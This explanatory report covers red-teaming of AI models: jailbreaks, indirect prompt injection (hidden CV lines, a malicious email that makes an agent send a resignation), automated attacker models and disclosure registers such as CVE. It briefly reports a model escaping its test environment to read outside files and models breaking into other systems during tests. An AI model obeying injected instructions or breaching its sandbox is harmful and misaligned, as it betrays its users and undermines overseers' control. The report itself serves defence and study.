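# Repeated red-teaming of AI models and agents, and the missing shared register of their vulnerabilities

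## How AI systems are attacked and how software flaws are normally reported

Red-teaming means testing a system by playing its adversary, to find failures before real attackers do. Companies that build large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) rely on it heavily because nobody can yet prove that a model's safeguards will hold. They attack their own systems, repair what they find and attack again. Makers of ordinary software do much the same, but they also have a common public register, which AI developers lack, where each known security flaw has a number that any vendor or user can look up.

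The term "red team" comes from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for a group, in-house or hired, that breaks into an organisation's networks with its permission and then reports how. The main difference from an ordinary penetration test is that the defenders get no warning. The term has a broader meaning for language models. The target is usually the model's behaviour, the test does not have to be a surprise, and typing prompts can be enough to carry it out.

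### Why words are enough to attack a language model

SQL injection, a long-known attack on websites, looks similar. A visitor types database commands into a form field, and a carelessly written site passes them to its database, which runs them. The well-understood fix is a "parameterised query", which sends the site's command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

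No such cure exists for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he wrote in December 2025 partly because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed the two attacks were alike. A language model takes in one stream of tokens (words or fragments of words) and calculates which token is likely to come next. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a web page all arrive in that stream, and nothing inside the model firmly separates instructions from other text. Developers can label the untrusted text or train the model to give priority to the real instructions. These measures make attacks harder but don't build that separation into the model, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

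A model's refusals have a related weakness. A chatbot generally declines to help with a weapon because developers trained it on examples of requests and preferred replies, not because a programmer wrote a rule forbidding the topic. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse similar requests, but it may not cover the same request placed inside a story or written in a rare language. Developers also have no finite list of bad inputs to check. David C makes the same complaint about filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

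A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Problems in machine-learning models are therefore often probabilistic, with no sharp line between an exploited state and an unexploited one, as *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) points out. A conventional bug tends to be easier to confirm because the tester can usually reproduce it.

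Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps repeating a trick that the developer has trained against may succeed less often. Either way, an attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had.

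### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and agents

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output that its developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker is the user, who gets the model to violate the developer's policy.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or its operator (the company running the service). In the direct form, the user supplies the instructions. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes an early case from 2023, in which Stanford student Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal Microsoft's hidden directions. In the indirect form, a third party with no access to the system puts the instructions in something the system will later process. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a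 line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model approves it.

The recruiter in that story has done nothing wrong and may never find out about the attack. Some attacks combine indirect injection with jailbreaking, but the main reason to distinguish them is that a jailbreaker wants the model to misbehave, while an indirect injection is an attack on the person the model is supposed to be working for.

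How much an attack can harm the victim depends on what the model can do. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code shell. Suppose a stranger sends an email with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading it to pass on a pancake recipe. If the recipient pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary, a successful injection only adds an unwanted recipe to the summary. If the recipient has an agent that reads the inbox by itself and can send mail, the same instruction may lead it to send the recipe to everyone in the address book, without anyone checking the message first.

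IBM describes a more harmful case, in which an attacker tricks a virtual assistant in this way into forwarding private documents. David C says such an attacker can do at most what they could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

People who report such problems use overlapping terms, and the differences matter later in this report. A flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a breach of policy has occurred. The recruiter's system has a flaw if it can copy one applicant's home address into another applicant's feedback letter without anyone trying to trick it. Its tendency to follow instructions hidden in a CV is a vulnerability, even if no applicant has ever tried to exploit it. An incident occurs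 when an unqualified applicant gets an interview that way. A vulnerability can exist for years without causing an incident, or it can cause thousands, so the number of vulnerabilities is a poor guide to the number of incidents, and vice versa.

### One software vulnerability, from report to repair

Software security normally uses coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Cattell and Ghosh describe about thirty years of this practice and note that it also protects the finder, who can cite the process as evidence of good faith if the vendor threatens legal action. Governments are still refining the process, and Jamison (2026), in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, reports new guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote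 with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the UK and the Netherlands.

A flaw in React illustrates the routine. React is a free code library, originally from Meta, that many websites use to build their pages, and some of its components run on the website's server. Those components converted data from incoming web requests into program objects in an unsafe way, so someone without an account could run any code they chose on the server by sending a crafted request. The flaw was about as severe as software flaws get, and the response was unusually quick but followed all the normal steps.

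Lachlan Davidson reported the problem on 29 November 2025 through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for such reports. Meta's security researchers confirmed it the next day, according to the timeline from React (2025), and a fix existed by 1 December. The owners of the affected websites had not yet heard about the problem, but the report still helped them because it had reached the people who could repair the code for every site at once.

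The React team kept the flaw under embargo for two more days while it tested the fix with hosting companies and related open-source projects. Some hosts added temporary safeguards that partly protected their customers before the public announcement, though the React team warned customers not to depend on them.

An older case shows more plainly what an embargo is for. curl is a tool for moving data across networks, and many applications contain its code without any visible sign of it. Jay Satiro reported a memory error in curl on 30 September 2023. The project wrote to Linux distributors on 3 October, and released the repaired version on 11 October together with its advisory, curl's *CVE-2023-38545* (2023). Help Net Security's *Curl project squashes high-severity bug in omnipresent libcurl library (CVE-2023-38545)* explains that the early warning let distributors prepare updated packages in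 advance. Linux users could then receive the repair as a routine update, even if they had never heard of curl. Embargoes often run much longer than these eleven days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in other companies' products, became known for giving vendors 90 days.

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a voluntary international programme, begun in 1999, that gives each publicly known software vulnerability a unique number. The programme delegates numbering to organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), each with a stated scope. Many are software makers who number the flaws in their own products; others are open-source projects, national response teams or research groups. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign a number, and that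 is often the product's maker. If the flaw is already public and this CNA declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to number it. In principle, this prevents a vendor from keeping a public flaw out of the register by ignoring it.

Meta is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and it supplied the record for React's flaw, CVE-2025-55182. A CVE number can circulate well before the flaw is public. Stenberg (2023), in *CVE-2023-38545 curl SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow*, used the number in the subject line of his notice to the distributors eight days before publication, so people in different companies could be sure they were working on the same problem.

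The rules require a single number where products share vulnerable code, but this can be hard to achieve. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, includes the vulnerable React code, and on 2 December GitHub, another CNA, reserved a separate number for the problem there. GitHub withdrew that number the next day as a duplicate, according to the entry from GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database. Next.js' *CVE-2025-66478*, the advisory for the framework's users, still carries the withdrawn number but gives the React flaw as the origin. Someone who searches for either number can therefore find the right problem.

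**Vulnerability type and severity.** A CVE record must identify the type of vulnerability, and should take it from a standard list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). React's flaw falls under CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, while the curl project filed its memory error under CWE-122, heap-based buffer overflow. Programmers who use neither product can check their own code for the same type of mistake. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, and React's flaw scored 10.0. Administrators commonly use the score to decide which repairs to make first, though it is a crude guide.

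**The patch and the public record.** On 3 December the React team released repaired versions and announced the flaw, but withheld the finer technical details until the repair had spread. A CNA must publish its record within 72 hours of disclosing a number it has assigned, and the record must name at least one affected product and link to a public source. Other bodies then copy the record and add to it. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added the weakness type and a list of affected React and Next.js versions on 5 December, as the change log in its *CVE-2025-55182* (2025) shows. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, republished the essentials in its own *CVE-2025-55182* (2025).

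Attackers also read these announcements. On 5 December, two days after publication, CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, with a repair deadline of 26 December. Four days later it moved the deadline up to 12 December. The flaw had led to incidents within a week of the first report, and the embargo had given defenders a head start of a few days at most.

Someone who runs a website with React's server components can check their version against the record. Version 19.1.1 is vulnerable, and 19.1.2 fixes the flaw. Software can make this check automatically because the databases also use a standard naming scheme for products, the Common Platform Enumeration. The curl project also publishes a machine-readable list of the known flaws in a given release, with the versions that introduced and fixed each one.

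Users may still be running vulnerable software after a fix exists. Debian's *CVE-2026-18924*, a page about a 2026 flaw in curl, lists the Linux distribution's established releases, bookworm and trixie, as still vulnerable, while the development versions have the fix. Debian's maintainers had judged the issue minor and left it for later. That may well be the right decision, but users can see it and disagree.

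The CVE register is useful but under strain, which matters to anyone who proposes it as the model for AI. In 2025 it nearly lost its US government funding. IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026) quotes the co-founder of one CNA as saying that some flaws get a number almost immediately while others wait weeks or months. The volume of reported flaws makes these delays worse, and AI tools add to it by speeding up discovery. More than 67,000 CVE records had appeared in 2026 by 18 September, and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA responded that month with a plan to improve the quality of records, but the plan has no targets or deadlines.

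The normal system for reporting software flaws also depends on repairs that AI developers can seldom offer. Installing React 19.1.2 closes that particular hole in a website, but training a model against one jailbreak only makes that jailbreak less likely to work, and the developer cannot easily tell how many similar ones remain. Developers respond by testing repeatedly, which raises the question of whether repeated testing is a sufficient defence. A company that builds an email agent on someone else's model, like a website owner who never met Lachlan Davidson, needs a register to learn about flaws that others have found. But it has only a handful of partial registers to consult, and experts disagree about whether CVE's definition of a vulnerability fits a model's behaviour at all. This leaves open whether AI needs its own version of the register.

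## Who red-teams AI systems, when and how

Most red-teaming of large AI models happens at the invitation of the company that built them. The company decides what the testers can see, how long they have and how much they may publish. A finding of "no serious jailbreaks" is stronger evidence if the testers had a month and full access than if they had an afternoon and a chat window.

The practice grew out of research. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions meant to provoke another into offensive replies, and collected tens of thousands of such replies. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic paid crowd workers to attack chatbots by hand and published nearly 39,000 of their attempts. In 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker convention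 in Las Vegas, took 50-minute turns attacking chatbots from eight companies. Those chatbots could do little except talk, whereas the models that companies test in late 2026 can send email, operate a computer and write working exploits for software flaws.

### Developers' own teams

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most evaluations in-house for the models it released in September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026). (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model.) The models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" version from training that has no safeguards, which lets testers see what an attacker would get if every safeguard failed. Anthropic engages crowd workers through outside platforms to do some of the adversarial testing.

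Unlike outside attackers, OpenAI's in-house red team can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the internal policies that the safeguards enforce. Both help the team work out why an attack failed and what to try next. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI also released in September 2026, the team reran old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on known attacks and searched for new methods. One measured portion of the automated work took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single A100 chip, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). That figure counts only the computing for the model under attack, not for the models attacking it.

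Retesting the old jailbreaks turned up no material regressions, but the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and continued to test them. The full results are in an internal report, which informed the decision to launch. The public summary omits details that might help an attacker. This is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the team found or how hard they were to find.

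In-house testing also continues after release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a rapid-response programme that investigates new findings around the clock.

### Contracted specialists

Developers hire outsiders for skills that their staff lack and for a fresh view of the system. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI used more than 400 external testers for GPT-5 in 2025. A group of that size can cover many fields, but most of its members probably won't learn how the safeguards fit together.

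OpenAI used a smaller, more experienced group of four private red-teaming organisations to look for jailbreaks in Astra. All four had tested earlier OpenAI models. They worked through a testing interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Security people call this grey-box access, which means that testers have more access than a customer but less than the developer. The testers sent OpenAI the full record of each successful attack so that its staff could reproduce it.

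OpenAI judged a jailbreak's severity by measuring first how much forbidden help it unlocked, and then how well the model still worked under it, because some jailbreaks degrade the model too much for it to be useful. For hacking, the second step used ExploitBench, a set of real software flaws for which the model tries to write exploits. None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met the criteria. OpenAI's own team did find new jailbreaks. The extra access or the extra computing power may explain the difference, but OpenAI does not state whether the jailbreaks its team found would have met the same criteria.

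Other contractors specialize in one kind of danger. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received a helpful-only version of Astra as well as versions with safeguards, so it could measure the model's knowledge and how much of it the safeguards blocked. The safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones.

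Anthropic likewise gives some external testers versions with and without safety training, and uses their results when deciding whether to launch. One of these testers saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the event as low severity, but it shows that outside testers sometimes find problems they were not looking for. VentureBeat lists the UK AI Security Institute and three companies or research groups (Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode) as Google's outside testers, but the list gives little indication of how thoroughly any of them tested.

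### Government institutes

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), do much of the official testing. Both work with developers by agreement. CAISI first evaluated what OpenAI's models could do in fields such as hacking and biology, and later red-teamed the ChatGPT Agent product, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a copy of an OpenAI announcement. The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards in May 2025, in an ongoing programme not tied to any single launch.

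The institutes report to the developer's technical staff during testing and sometimes publish a summary. After testing GPT-5.5, the UK institute announced that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the requests a safeguard should block. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out forbidden material on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied for the test. A developer has an obvious reason not to publicize such a result, so a tester that can announce it is useful.

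### Competitions and bug bounties

Anyone with the skill can attack models in public competitions. The security company Gray Swan runs online arenas in which people compete to break AI agents. Competitors usually see only what a user or a malicious third party would see, and the organiser and its sponsors receive the attacks. Good attacks are later reused as tests. For example, OpenAI had Gray Swan test Astra with 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's early 2026 arenas.

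Anthropic has also used a live bug bounty to test several of its products for prompt injection. Bounties can run for as long as a product is on sale, and they reach people developers wouldn't think to hire, but programmes differ considerably in what the developer does with a report.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 to bring in independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same that month. Both companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The "embedded evaluators" have a wider job than red-teamers, because they can study how a company trains and tests its models and ask its staff about it, whereas a contracted red-teamer mostly sees the model.

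Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

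A more independent team arrived on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were working in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six have company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, by default, the models' architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic can remove passages that fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic removed too much.

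On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to check four claims, one of which is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not get OpenAI's models to work covertly against the company. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report any refusal to confirm. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi approves of the four organisations but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access Altman promised.

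The right to publish was hard to settle. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies reasonably worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, but the details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

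Team size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Evaluators also need employees to talk to them freely. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

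### One round of testing on an email assistant

In this invented example of how red-teaming work fits together, a small company sells an email assistant that runs on a large developer's model. The assistant can read and search a customer's inbox, draft replies and send them.

**Scope and threat model.** The company decides to test the whole assistant, including its filters and tools, on dummy accounts full of made-up mail. It rules out attacks on the mail provider's servers, which belong to someone else. It writes a threat model, a short description of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. The main attacker is a stranger who can email the customer, can't see the assistant's instructions and wants to read private mail. The company adds a case with no attacker, in which the customer knows two people called Anna and the assistant sends a reply to the wrong one. It also decides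 in advance to count a test as a failure if a message the customer did not ask for leaves the account, or if a message reaches someone the customer did not intend.

**Manual attack.** Two testers spend a couple of days trying whatever they can think of. Instructions in the body of an email mostly fail, because the company labels that text as untrusted before the model reads it. One tester then notices that calendar invitations don't get the label. She hides an instruction in an invitation, and the assistant forwards an old invoice to her.

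**Automated attack.** To find out how far the problem extends, the company now sets up 100 scenarios with different mail and goals. An attacker model makes ten attempts at each, some through invitations and some through other routes.

**Grading.** A program checks the outbox of each dummy account and counts 60 successes in 1,000 attempts, an attack success rate of 6%. But an attacker with ten attempts per scenario succeeds at least once in 22% of scenarios. Both figures are correct, so a company that wanted to look good could quote only the 6% and leave out the number of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 6% chance, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 46% of scenarios. The actual figure is much lower because the successes cluster, mostly in scenarios with calendar invitations, so the company knows where to look.

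Drafts are harder to check than an outbox. The company uses another model to look for private information in them, and someone who reads a sample of its verdicts finds that it has been wrongly counting drafts that only warn the customer about a suspicious instruction. Professionals make similar mistakes. Gray Swan and Anthropic had to correct the grading in a prompt-injection benchmark that Gray Swan maintains with the UK institute, according to *Gray Swan*, a summary of Gray Swan's work.

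**Triage.** The company then decides what to repair first. The invitation problem comes first because any stranger could exploit it without the victim clicking on anything. The confusion between the two Annas comes next because, although less dramatic, it probably happens every week without any attack. The rude limerick that a tester got the assistant to write about his boss can wait, since only the tester would see it.

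**Repair.** The company starts labelling calendar invitations as untrusted and makes the assistant ask the customer before it writes to a new address. The approval step won't prevent a mix-up between the two Annas if the customer already writes to both, so the assistant now shows the full address when names are similar. The company also sends its records to the model's developer, since only the developer can train the model to resist such instructions.

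**Regression test.** The company reruns the 60 successful attacks, with some new variations, to check that the repairs work. It also reruns a set of ordinary tasks, because an assistant that ignored every invitation would pass the security test but be useless. The model's output varies, so an attack that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Even if an attack fails in all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. The company then adds the attacks to a permanent collection that it reruns before every release, much as OpenAI does with jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

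The next round starts when something important changes. The developer may release a new model, which may be vulnerable to attacks that the old one resisted. The company may give the assistant a new tool, such as access to stored files, so that an attack with the same success rate can do more damage. Or someone may publish a new class of attack that earlier rounds did not test. Large developers go through a similar cycle before they decide whether to release a model, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

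### How automated red-teaming works

Automated red-teaming needs an attacker model, a target and a judge. The attacker receives a goal, such as making the email assistant send a message to an outside address, and writes an attack. The target responds, using its tools in a closed test environment. The judge, which may be another model or a simple program like the outbox check, scores the result. The attacker uses the score to improve its next attempt.

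The attacker model can improve in two ways. It can read the target's response and adjust its approach within the same conversation, as a human would. The developer can also train it by reinforcement learning, which changes the model to make attempts like those that scored well more likely.

A reward for success alone has a drawback, which Perez and colleagues ran into in 2022. When they pushed their attacker hard towards success, it settled on asking the chatbot again and again what it would do if it were invisible. This worked well but told the researchers about only one weakness. Developers can therefore add a reward for variety. In a simple version, the reward for an attempt is

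*R* = *s* + λ*d*

where *s* is the judge's score for success, *d* measures how different the attempt is from earlier ones, and λ sets how much variety counts. Suppose λ is 0.5. A near-copy of an old attack with *s* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.1 earns 0.95, while a fresh attack with *s* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.8 earns 1.1. The attacker then has a reason to keep exploring.

Developers can also train the target on the successful attacks, as OpenAI does with an attacker it calls GPT-Red. This training may make the target resistant to GPT-Red but leave it vulnerable to other attackers. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of Astra from an attacker it had not used to produce training data.

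The judge may be the weakest part. If it counts some harmless kind of output as a success, a trained attacker will find that mistake and produce the same kind of output thousands of times, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

People also remain better at noticing kinds of failure that nobody thought to include in the attacker model's goal. In the email example, the attacker model could produce many variations on the calendar trick, but a person had to think of using calendars first. An attacker model with broader instructions might have found the trick too, and people's advantage may well shrink as models improve. People still have to decide which failures matter, which depends partly on what the company owes its customers.

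Smaller companies don't have to build all this themselves. NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak sends a large collection of known attacks to a model, checks the responses with automatic detectors and reports which attacks succeeded. Microsoft's open-source PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Tool) provides components for building custom tests. Users connect their own target, choose how to transform prompts and score the results, and can have one model attack another over a long conversation. The email company could run garak on the underlying model in an afternoon to look for known weaknesses. But it would have to build its own test, perhaps with PyRIT, to find out whether the assistant leaks mail through calendar invitations.

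### Microsoft's hundred products

*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) covers more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. The team starts by asking what a system can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to the attacks that could cause harm there. The same weakness in a model may be trivial in a writing aid but dangerous in a tool that handles medical records.

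Microsoft's testers found that simple attacks, such as hand-written prompts or text placed in an image, often worked as well as academic researchers' attacks that use a model's internal calculations to find the most effective input. They also found ordinary software flaws. Testing only the model would have missed one in a video-processing product, where an outdated component could have let an attacker reach internal systems through an uploaded file.

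Some of the failures involved no attacker. The team examined how a chatbot responded to people in distress, such as someone grieving or thinking about self-harm. PyRIT could help generate many such conversations, but people, including experts, had to judge whether a reply was harmful. The team also stresses the need for testers who know other languages and cultures, because an attack or an insult may depend on a particular language or culture.

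The report concludes that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, and it is useful for showing how broad that work is. But it is a company's account of its own products, with a few chosen cases and no overall success rates, so readers can't judge from it how much safer those products became.

### No agreed way to do it

In December 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and industry. Participants acknowledged that there were no best practices for red-teaming (CSET, 2025). They mostly agreed that it involves playing an adversary, though some practitioners dispute even that. People also used the term "red-teaming" for measuring what a model can do, which is a different task. Someone testing whether a model can write an exploit wants it to try its best, while someone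 testing safeguards wants to know whether it will refuse.

CSET warns that readers often take red-teaming as a guarantee. A red team can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, and its results describe the model at one moment under particular conditions. Most exercises also test a model alone, which misses failures that arise when it is connected to other services. Companies publish little about their methods, so others can't easily learn from them or judge the quality of the testing.

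CSET suggests that tests of safeguards always include a version of the model without them, to show how much difference they make. SecureBio could do roughly this with Astra. CSET also suggests that testers measure how much they have to change a prompt before it gets past each version of a model.

Nearly two years later, people who do this work still describe similar problems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary.

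The published numbers are also hard to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic gave attackers up to 200 attempts in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, and that OpenAI reported its results for GPT-5 differently. In Gray Swan's test of Astra, attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases when the attacker had 15 attempts. Comparing that figure with a 200-attempt result for another model wouldn't show which model is safer, because the number of attempts differs and the attackers' skill may differ too. OpenAI is now working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which would at least give developers a shared definition of a severe one.

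## The case for repeated testing as the main defence

The case for repeated testing as the main defence starts from the premise that there is no proof a model's safeguards will hold. It also depends on claims about how attackers and AI systems change, and any of these could be wrong.

### Why one test before release isn't enough

Engineers can prove some things about some programs, for example that a small piece of encryption code never reads memory it shouldn't. They can't prove that a chatbot will refuse every harmful request, because they have no exact definition of a harmful request and no way to check the model's answer to every possible wording of one.

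Spring and Bawa point out in *AI Red Teaming*, a blog post for CISA, that ordinary software has a similar problem. They cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem allows proofs about particular programs, so it doesn't rule out a proof about a language model. Experience is a better reason for pessimism. Researchers have studied adversarial examples (images altered so that a classifier mislabels them) for over a decade and have made little progress on robustness, according to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025). If someone built a model that reliably kept instructions separate from other text, the case for constant testing against prompt injection would be much weaker.

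The next premise is that attackers adapt. Google DeepMind tried several published defences on its Gemini models, including "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text for the model. Some worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against attacks adapted to the defence. The company's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) warns that testing a defence only against fixed attacks gives "a false sense of security". Google DeepMind therefore runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini (*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, 2025).

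Attacks from outside have changed too. Early prompt injections were often blunt commands, but OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attackers adopting the methods of con artists. In one example from 2025, an email posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and claimed that the reader's assistant had permission to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. If most attackers just reused old tricks, a fixed set of tests would catch most attacks, and the expensive search for new ones would matter less.

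Systems also change. When Anthropic gave Claude a browser in 2025, it had to test for attacks that hardly make sense in a chat window, such as instructions in a tab's title or in hidden form fields. But a new model may keep much of the old one's resistance, as GPT-6 Astra did when OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against it. If that keeps happening, test results will go out of date more slowly than the argument for repeated testing assumes, at least for attacks that developers already know.

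If these premises hold, the results of a pre-release test soon go out of date, and security comes to depend on finding and fixing vulnerabilities faster than attackers can exploit them.

### OpenAI's Atlas loop

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type on the user's behalf. In December 2025 OpenAI updated the agent after the company's automated red-teaming found a new class of prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the process behind the update.

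OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had found that text while working. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result would. The attacker uses this record to revise its draft and tries again, often several times, before settling on a final version.

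The attacker, like OpenAI's in-house red team, can see reasoning that outsiders can't. OpenAI hopes that this access, its knowledge of its own defences and its computing power will let it find attacks before anyone else does.

Earlier automated red-teaming mostly produced simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single wrong use of a tool. The Atlas attacker could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it used some strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, the attacker puts a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email, treats it as an instruction and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply.

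OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work. By the time it published the post, it had given one of these versions to all Atlas users. Its staff also study the records of successful attacks for weaknesses outside the model, for example in the monitoring or the agent's safety instructions. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it and put it through the same loop.

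OpenAI concedes that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and it expects to work on the problem for years. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check what they are approving and give narrow instructions.

The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. One difference is that a con that fools one employee may not fool the next, whereas Atlas users share the same agent, so a single injection might work against many of them. But OpenAI can protect them all by retraining one model, and companies have no equivalent way to protect their employees.

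The post gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so it is much better evidence of how the loop works than of its effectiveness.

### GPT-Red and the attacks nobody has found yet

A developer's head start only helps if the developer finds the weaknesses that attackers would otherwise have used. Suppose an agent has 50 weaknesses, all equally easy to find, and the developer fixes 40. An attacker who tries one of the original 50 at random will now fail four times out of five. If the agent has 50,000 weaknesses, fixing 40 makes almost no difference. A large model probably has far too many to fix one at a time, so the case for repeated testing depends on whether training against known attacks also stops unknown ones.

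OpenAI has published better evidence on this since Atlas. *GPT‑Red* (2026), a July announcement, introduces the attacker that the company used to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red learned by self-play, training at the same time as a group of defending models. It earned a reward when an attack succeeded, while the defenders earned theirs by resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't win by refusing to do anything.

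The rules limited GPT-Red to what a real attacker might control, such as one search result or a few unimportant files, and an attack that broke the rules earned no reward. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged GPT-Red to vary its methods. This training took roughly as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

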